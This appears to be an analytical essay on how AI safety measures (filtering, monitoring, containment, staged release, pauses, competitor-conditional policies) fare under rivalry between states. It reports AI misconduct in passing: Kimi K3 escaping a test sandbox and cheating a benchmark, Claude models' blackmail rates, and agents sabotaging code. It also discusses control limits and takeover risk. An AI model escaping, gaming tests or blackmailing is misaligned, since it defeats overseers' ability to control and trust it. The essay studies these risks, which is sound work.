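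Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a fairly undemanding limit on marginal risk, since the frontier includes the best closed models. The filtering did keep the released model from outscoring DeepSeek's open model, as the unfiltered version would have. But an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead, and anyone who has the Kimi weights can train the model on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

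A company that keeps its weights private may have a less drastic option. Researchers at Anthropic have studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which serves both defence and attack, to specific modules of a model. The developer could switch those modules off for most users and leave them on for users it trusts.

### Monitoring, permissions and containment

Developers use control methods in case alignment training has failed. To monitor its AI agents, a developer records what they do, has a second AI system read the records, and employs people to examine whatever that system flags. This gives the developer a chance to stop a harmful action, or at least to learn of it soon afterwards. The developer pays for the extra computing and staff, and loses time whenever an agent must wait for approval. Monitoring also depends on the reviewers being able to understand the agents' work and having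 the authority to halt it.

Restricted permissions limit the damage an agent can do undetected. The developer gives the agent only the files, tools and network connections that its task needs. This takes little computing but makes the agent less useful, since it has to stop and ask more often. The developer must also set up the restrictions carefully. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached the internet from a test environment because of a configuration flaw. Paganini's *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* reports that Frontier Security, which revealed the incident, recommended denying network access by default and auditing the commands and traffic as well as the final score.

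Containment keeps the model's weights inside a secured data centre. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the AI 2040 proposal, describes data centres where people are searched for storage devices and outgoing connections are so slow that copying the weights would take decades. For example, Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take about 30 years to pass through a connection limited to 3,000 bytes a second. The same connection could carry around 500 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a company with millions of customers. The tightest containment is therefore better suited to models a developer uses internally than to models it sells.

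Rivalry makes containment harder because the security measures around an AI must also keep out a foreign state's spies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that a company may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. Even a government would have trouble securing the hardware, because the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing for key data centre components. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an adversary could compromise many of these components. Replacing the suppliers would be slow and expensive, and a project without hostile rivals would have much less reason to do it.

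### Why these measures survive distrust

An AI agent that sabotages code usually sabotages its owner's code first. AI companies use their own models for programming and research, so they are the first to benefit from fixing unreliable ones. A state that trains and monitors its AI systems well benefits whether or not its rival does the same, and it doesn't have to trust the rival's claims or reveal anything about its own work.

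Rivalry also gives governments with no interest in AI safety a reason to pay for containment. A secure data centre protects the developer's lead as well as the public, and that lead is worth very little if spies can copy the best model.

Self-interest is a weaker motive for safety when the likely harm comes from strangers misusing a model. A hacker with an open-weight model could attack victims anywhere, so the developer's own country bears only part of the damage. Still, rivals can each have selfish reasons to keep hacking tools out of circulation. Baptista notes that a week before Moonshot's release, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware, citing possible attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems.

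Alignment training and control do not make a rival's AI any safer, so even a state that applies both perfectly to its own systems removes only the danger from those systems.

### How the safety tax uses up a lead

A developer in a race needs to know how quickly its safeguards will use up its lead. Suppose it is *L* months ahead and its safeguards slow its progress by a fraction *t*. If its rival is otherwise equally fast and adopts no safeguards, the lead disappears after *L*/*t* months. A three-month lead lasts more than twelve years if safeguards slow progress by 2%, two and a half years if they slow it by 10%, and six months if they slow it by 50%.

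A one-time delay is easier to bear than a recurring one. If a developer with a three-month lead spends one month building a monitoring system that then causes almost no further delay, the developer keeps a two-month lead.

This calculation may understate how much control slows a developer. As AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, anything that slows them also delays those faster successors, so the lost time compounds. Control restricts these internal research agents the most, because they work with the developer's most sensitive code and can do the most harm.

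In the Anthropic study, Kutasov and colleagues measured how much training data each method needed, while Moonshot measured how much hacking ability it removed. Both results suggest that the methods need little extra computing and only slightly reduce ordinary usefulness. The figures can't be converted into months of lead, because neither study measured delay.

Safety methods that barely slow development matter most under rivalry, because developers will adopt them without a treaty. Suppose two developers each pose one unit of risk. A method that halves the risk with almost no slowdown might appeal to both, and the total would fall from 2 to 1. A method that removes 80% of the risk but slows a developer by a third might appeal only to the more careful one, and the total would fall only to 1.2. The more careful developer would also start to fall behind, leaving its less careful rival in the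 lead. If a common authority could impose either method on both developers, the second would clearly be better, because it would reduce the total to 0.4.

This reasoning assumes that the reckless developer has the method that needs few resources, or can invent it. Whether a state should share such methods with its rival is a separate question, and sharing them has its own dangers.

### When a cheap method gives false confidence

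A safety method that is easy to apply and seems to work also gives a government an excuse to develop AI as fast as it can. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a real improvement in safety could raise the overall risk by making both sides bolder. An imaginary improvement would be worse, because both sides would be just as bold without the added protection.

*Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on traps similar to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after this sort of training, but in situations very different from the training data it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider training this close to the test risky because it hides misalignment without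 removing much of it.

The problem came from judging a remedy with the same kind of scenario used to train it, not from the low cost. The advice dataset was the smallest of those compared, yet it produced the best results on the broader audits. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping some tests out of training. This is inexpensive but takes discipline, particularly when the next model is due and the score on a reserved test is poor. A race makes that discipline harder to maintain, and no outside body can enforce it across rival states.

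### The capability limit of control

Control is likely to stop working at some level of capability. The AI may become able to do things that the safeguards cannot contain, or the safeguards may restrict the AI so much that it does too little useful work to justify running it. For example, people might have to spend weeks understanding each result before they can let the AI proceed. In a race, a developer may reach the second limit sooner because it compares its closely supervised AI with a rival's unsupervised one.

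Nobody knows where either limit lies. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that careful control could contain AIs about as capable as the best human minds, but not a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects a race to end badly before anyone finds out where the limits are. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he considers loss of control more likely than not under present conditions, because progress would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to follow. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence that their alignment training methods will keep working as models grow more capable, and they describe aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem.

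The AI 2040 proposal relies heavily on control, but under much easier conditions than a state would face among rivals.

| | One state among rivals | AI 2040 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the AIs | The developer's own staff and AI monitors | AIs from other companies and countries, backed by human monitors |
| How capable the AIs become | As capable as competition demands | About the level of top human geniuses, for roughly ten years |
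| Whether people can read the AIs' reasoning | Only while readable reasoning costs little | Yes, because no race rewards faster but unreadable designs |
| Whose consent it needs | Nobody's | That of the United States and China |

The ceiling on capability probably makes the biggest difference. If both governments keep their AIs below the level at which control fails, safeguards can improve while the danger stays roughly constant. Without an agreed ceiling, a developer that reaches that level must either pause and let its lead shrink or continue without effective control.

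Monitors from other companies would help because they are less likely to share the faults of the model they watch. A state could get some of this benefit without a treaty by requiring its own companies to monitor one another's most powerful agents. It could hardly use a rival state's AI as a monitor, because it would have to trust that AI not to pass on what it read. A Chinese monitor in a Californian data centre, for example, would have to read an experiment to notice that an agent was sabotaging it. The AI 2040 proposal would reduce this risk by having both countries publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, which would leave a foreign monitor far fewer secrets to steal.

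## Staged deployment and pauses when a rival is close behind

Staged deployment and pauses fit less easily into a race than training and monitoring, which a developer can do on one model while it builds the next. Both measures work by giving people time to find and fix problems. Testers need weeks to find the faults in a new model, and software companies need months to repair the weaknesses it exposes. A developer without close rivals can wait for both, but one that is only three months ahead may have to cut the testing or the repairs short.

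### The stages of a cautious release

A cautious release of a model with dangerous skills might have four stages. First, the developer's own staff use the model on the company's servers, where monitors record what it does. This shows how it behaves over long, real tasks, which tests imitate badly. Next, the developer invites selected testers, such as government institutes and specialist firms, to try to get past the model's safeguards, and fixes the ones that fail. Third, it gives the model to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and other widely used software, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. Finally, the developer releases the model to the public.

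Each stage uses up lead time if the next model has to wait for it. Even if the developer keeps training the next model in the meantime, its lead with the current model runs out as the rival develops an equally capable one. Once the rival releases that model with open weights, attackers no longer need the developer's model, and defenders lose their advantage.

### How much fits into a lead

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival. It plans one month of tests, two months in which only defenders have access, and a two-month pause in which its researchers work on alignment and nobody makes the model more capable. For simplicity, assume it makes no other progress during this time. The plan takes five months, which leaves one month of its lead.

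Suppose the lead is really three months, because a spy has stolen the developer's training methods or the rival has learned a lot by copying the model's answers.

| Plan | Months needed | Left from a six-month lead | Left from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Tests, then defenders-only access | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tests, then an alignment pause | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tests, then defenders-only access and the pause together | 3 | 3 | 0 |
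| All three, one after another | 5 | 1 | Two months short |

The developer can no longer do all three one after another. It could give defenders access during the pause, since mostly different people would work on each, but then any delay would let the rival overtake it.

It also matters when the developer finds out how close the rival is. If it still believes it is six months ahead, it will run the tests and the defenders' stage as planned, and start its alignment pause just as the rival catches up. Its managers will then be under great pressure to cancel the pause.

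The shorter lead is closer to the actual one. Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in December 2026. American companies may have even smaller leads over one another. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that they are "rarely more than a few months apart".

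### The head start Anthropic gave defenders

Anthropic's releases of its Mythos models in 2026 give some idea of how long the defenders' stage needs to be. On 7 April the company launched Project Glasswing, which offers its frontier models to security researchers so that they can find and repair software flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, and that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic later gave access to 150 more organisations. It was still widening access in steps in October, six months after the launch, when it merged Glasswing with another access programme and sorted users into three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). In November it released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws and less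 likely to break out of test environments, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

Defenders have found far more flaws than they have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the totals as of 2 November, nearly seven months after the launch, from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

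| What happened to the findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Found through Glasswing | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers and awaiting a fix | 4,866 |
| Publicly fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to 0.6% of everything found and 4% of the confirmed flaws. Fixing has also slowed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in early September, and maintainers added only 15 in the next two months. Even at the average rate since April, about 31 a month, they would need more than thirteen years to fix the remaining confirmed flaws.

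These totals probably understate what Glasswing achieved, because partners may have fixed their own private code without telling anyone, and one fix in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds elsewhere. Still, it is fairly clear that the delay comes from checking the reports. In October Anthropic said that it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and that it lacked the people to check them faster. Sending unchecked reports straight to maintainers moves that work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

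A two-month head start looks too short. The ratings company Moody's found that flaws typically take three months to patch even when attackers are already exploiting them, according to the magazine that published Poireault's article.

Defenders probably had somewhat longer than that with Mythos Preview. Barry puts the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyberattack skills. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, a model that anyone could download would have matched it in October or November 2026. Another American company could have matched it sooner, but that company could also have restricted access to its model.

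### What a rival gains during a pause

During a pause, a rival can catch up with the paused model and then pass it. The research nonprofit METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

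At that rate, a developer that continues for *t* months multiplies its time horizon by 2^(*t*/3.6), or about 1.8 for three months. Suppose the leader's best model has a horizon of 27 hours, about the longest METR has measured in a public model, and the rival is three months behind on the same trend, at about 15 hours. If the leader pauses, the rival catches up after three months and reaches 48 hours after six. After a year, the rival's horizon is ten times what it was when the pause began.

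The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% change would put the three-month factor between 1.7 and 1.9. The horizons themselves are much less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affected both developers' models equally would cancel out when they are compared.

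It's less certain that the rival is on the same trend. A Chinese developer with far less compute may progress more slowly than the American leaders, and one that depends on copying them will slow down when they stop releasing anything new. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to a model's time horizon. A horizon 1.8 times as long might make little difference to some risks but allow a model to complete a cyberattack it could not finish before.

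### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes principles for American legislation. It rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

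Amodei proposes a waiting period instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, an AI Futures Project post, quotes the passage in full. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people intervening or understanding what they do.

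Developers normally use a model internally before releasing it. This rule would change that order by making them wait to use the model for AI research, the internal use that speeds up a race the most. As worded, the rule seems to let them test the model, use it for alignment work or sell it in the meantime.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment, in which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment.

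The table shows median estimates from Lifland's forecasting model of how much time these measures would gain. All of the estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, much less than the longer wait. Anthropic continues its research during the pretraining delay with the models it already has, whereas a waiting period slows every round in which one model helps to build the next.

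A two-week delay would use up little of a three-month lead, but a delay of three and a half to five months would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept their pace and only American ones had to wait. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. That is plausible for the first few months, given the gap in compute, but it would be harder to defend if the agency kept extending the wait.

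Other critics consider the waits far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead allows, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, the waits that one country can make alone without losing its lead are too short for researchers to solve the alignment problem, though they could still give researchers and governments some time to prepare.

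### A roadmap for a company slightly ahead

The alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI 2040 proposal covers a company operating without an agreement. It assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead, a slightly wider range than the 2 to 9 months in Greenblatt's Plan C. The company's leaders are willing to make sacrifices, but they also want to win and tend to favour going ahead. The roadmap divides their work into four phases.

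| Phase | When it begins | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safeguards while AI systems are too weak to be a major threat by themselves |
| Mitigation and elicitation | When AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research | Guards against AIs that secretly work against it, and gets as much safety research from them as it can |
| Pause | When AIs have the ability to take over AI and safety research, even if nobody can trust them yet | Stops raising their general capability and works on making them trustworthy |
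| After the handoff | When people pass the management of AI development to the AIs | Leaves the AIs to build safe successors while they outpace or stall competitors |

The company pauses late because it can use its lead only once, and a month of safety research with highly capable AI assistants should achieve more than a month with today's. It must also keep some of its lead for the last phase, or the AIs in charge will have to rush the development of their successors. A company with a three-month lead that reserved one month for the last phase could pause for two months.

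Pausing late makes sense only if control can keep the danger fairly low until then. If control is likely to fail sooner, stopping earlier may be better, although under the roadmap a company would still accept some risk of losing control to save time for the final preparations. A company with an unusually long lead could pause at both points.

The advice changes again if security is poor. Suppose American companies coordinate well with one another, but China makes slow progress by itself and advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods. The American companies would gain little by going faster, because each advance would soon reach China too, and they would lose little by slowing down, because China would have less to take. The roadmap suggests that in this case they might match the pace China would set without the leaks, and perhaps never stop completely. This depends on knowing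 how much of China's progress comes from leaks, because a company that overestimated the share would slow down while China kept advancing.

The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan, because a company with so little time must sometimes proceed when the risk is high. It also says that real companies will probably behave less sensibly than the plan recommends. One alternative is for the company to stop, let competitors overtake it and give its safety research to whoever ends up in front, but the roadmap says few chief executives are likely to agree to that.

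### Protecting weights and research

If a project without rivals had its model stolen, its main worry would be misuse. Among rival states, theft also uses up the time the developer had for tests and pauses, and the thief can train away the model's safeguards. Good security therefore protects the other safety measures, and a developer may reasonably delay a model to improve security, as Anthropic did in November.

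How worthwhile that trade is depends on how much the delay actually shortens the lead. Suppose a theft would shorten it by three months. If a six-week delay shortens the lead by six weeks, it makes up for the lost time only if it lowers the chance of theft by 46 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. If it shortens the lead by only the two or three days that Lifland estimates, a reduction of about three points is enough.

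RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should keep out amateurs, and SL3 should stop criminal gangs and many dishonest employees. SL4 should withstand most of the ordinary operations of the world's leading hacking agencies, and SL5 should withstand most of the top-priority operations of the very best agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. SL4 may be too low, because a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would surely make stealing the best model a top priority.

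Under the policy, the security a developer needs also depends on who belongs to a credible safety regime. A developer should prepare for the strongest likely attackers outside any such regime, but "actors" inside one need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. If that includes states, an agreement between the United States and China could spare both a great deal of expensive protection. The reasoning is that a thief bound by the same safety rules as the owner cannot do much more harm with the model than the owner could. But a state might join the regime, steal the weights anyway and keep them in case the agreement collapsed. The exemption therefore depends on being able to check that each state keeps the rules.

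A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Secure data centres don't prevent this, because the rival needs only the access an ordinary customer has. The rival doesn't get the weights and still needs a good model of its own and the compute to train it, so distillation is more likely to shorten a lead than to eliminate it. A small amount of text can be enough to pass on a particular habit, as in Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice.

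Staged deployment gives some protection against copying. A rival can collect few of the model's outputs while only employees and known testers have access, but it can collect more once the public release begins. The developer can then check customers' identities, limit how much each can ask, look for groups of accounts sending similar questions, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. These measures all inconvenience honest customers, and hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to notice problems with the model.

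### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

When a developer hides more from its rivals, everyone else also learns less about the dangers of its work. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

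That is a reasonable concern in a race, since evidence of how a company speeds up its research would partly show rivals how to do the same. But a government or the public would need that evidence to decide whether the company should slow down. A developer could also cite this concern to hide a failure, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission about the company's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

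As a remedy, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access employees have. METR's investigation shows that this helps mainly when readers trust the evaluator. METR saw the confidential evidence, published its main conclusions about risk and disclosed where they depended on material it could not release. Readers had to trust its judgement of that material, which a rival government is unlikely to do.

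They can also reach different conclusions from the company. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, meaning about twice the pace before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on the public version of METR's report, that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has reached the point at which its policy recommends SL4 security.

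## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that would lose too much by stopping alone may promise to be careful only if its rivals are careful too. The first conditional commitments concerned only the developer's own model. American companies have since added conditions about their competitors, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy around such conditions.

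### Threshold, test, safeguard, stop

A developer making a conditional commitment first names a threshold, a capability at which its present safeguards would no longer be enough. It then tests whether each new model has reached that threshold. If a model has, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, or stop training or deploying the model if it can't do so in time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, worked this way. One threshold concerned models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Once a model crossed this threshold, the company needed protections known as ASL-3, which include tighter security and AI filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Under its March 2025 rules, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had installed the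 stronger safeguards and checked that the model needed nothing more.

The test turned out to be harder than Anthropic expected. In February 2026, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time one finished. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without being certain that its new model required it. This was cautious, but a company that isn't sure it has crossed a threshold has trouble persuading others to act.

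The threshold for automated research is harder still to judge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI-driven progress at twice the normal rate can be enough to meet it. If effective compute (a measure that combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of methods) grew ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

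On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, days after warning them that it might soon do so. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself.

### How Anthropic rewrote the RSP

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how the promise to stop changed. The table adds the later revisions.

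| Version | Promise to stop | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
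| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise | Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | The same |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. It was still the current policy in mid-November.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic later dropped that promise because of what it calls a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The paused company could also no longer do safety research at the frontier.

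Anthropic had other reasons for changing its policy. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best state hackers. Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it into an expensive upgrade or a pause.

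The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
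| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest dangers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
| Being able to sabotage important work unnoticed | Report on the AI's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring | Make a strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
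| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Record and check all critical AI development, research better security and assess alignment | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI itself |

The plans in the middle column can still produce results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. But the company describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. The right-hand column gives the company's view of what would keep catastrophic risk low, and the company doesn't promise to do all of that alone.

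### Three promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
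| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

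Anthropic's November announcement may have brought the first scenario closer, since the company now expects dramatic acceleration. But the promise applies only if its competitors are clearly further away, and Amodei has described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The promise also ends once the lead is gone, so with a three-month lead it would produce roughly three months of delay.

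A rival state cannot easily prove that it has no secret project, and if it knows that the leader will pause when safely ahead, it has a reason to look weaker than it is. To judge whether it is ahead, Anthropic would therefore have to rely on its own government's intelligence and on outside estimates, such as those of China's computing capacity. This evidence can make it seem unlikely that China has secretly built an equivalent model, but it can't rule out that China has stolen an American one.

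Because the second scenario refers to "every" competitor, a single one that keeps silent about its safeguards is enough to stop the promise from applying. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, and only one of them, Shanghai AI Lab, is Chinese. Besides a framework, outsiders would need test results and records of how the safeguards perform. Anthropic redacted much of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers. A Chinese company would have the same reason to hide its evidence, and its government might have other reasons. A state that wanted Anthropic to slow down could also exaggerate its own safeguards.

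Rivals are most likely to supply the kind of evidence that general upleveling requires, but this is also the scenario in which Anthropic promises least. If a company publishes a better safeguard, Anthropic can test the method on its own models without trusting the company's account. Moonshot shared something similar when it described removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. That example probably wouldn't trigger Anthropic's promise, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, but a similar result for biological weapons might.

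Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, so its default matters a great deal. Version 3.0 of its policy reversed that default. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors had weaker ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The weaker safeguards therefore now stay in place when Anthropic doesn't know what a rival is doing, which is normal between rivals who hide their work from each other.

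### Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. As Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe the clause, OpenAI sets itself four conditions:

- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
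- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It must share information to support that claim.

The first condition constrains OpenAI the most. The third prevents OpenAI from lowering its safety standards to a rival's level, but would allow standards that are only slightly higher.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found less detailed references to competitors' models at four other companies, besides Anthropic's clause of the time:

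| Company | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as "critical" only if the catastrophe in question would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers whether a model gives a material advantage over public research and existing tools |

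Google DeepMind had already dropped a broader statement that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic replaced its clause in 2026, and the other companies may have revised theirs too. European transport regulators apply nearly the opposite principle, that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one.

### When matching a weaker rival adds to the danger

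The case for these clauses is strongest when the risk is deliberate misuse. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and a skilled attacker has a 5% chance of getting help with a weapon from A's model and a 40% chance from B's. If every attacker can use either model and knows which is less protected, they will all choose B's. Company A could then lower its safeguards to B's level without changing the attackers' 40% chance of getting help. But if half the attackers can use only A's model, the average chance is 22.5% while A keeps its safeguards and rises to 40% if A lowers them to B's level.

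Accidents work differently, because people have them with whichever model they already use. Suppose A has 30 million users and one serious incident a year per million users, such as somebody following dangerous medical advice. B has 20 million users and ten incidents per million. That makes 30 + 200 = 230 incidents a year in total. If A lowers its safety standards to B's, the total rises to 300 + 200 = 500.

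| | A keeps its safeguards | A matches B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' success rate, if all can use both models | 40% | 40% |
| Attackers' success rate, if half can use only A's model | 22.5% | 40% |
| Accidents a year | 230 | 500 |

If A stayed slightly safer than B, at nine incidents per million, the total would still be 470. That would satisfy OpenAI's third condition but surely not its first.

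Williams, Dreksler and colleagues give another reason why matching a rival can increase misuse. Two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, so the attacker in the example might get part of the help from each. They also warn that safety standards can erode in small steps. If ten successive changes each raised the total risk by 5%, an increase that might look negligible, the risk would end up 63% higher. Standards could also erode suddenly if one careless release led several companies to lower their safeguards at once.

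### How companies misjudge their rivals

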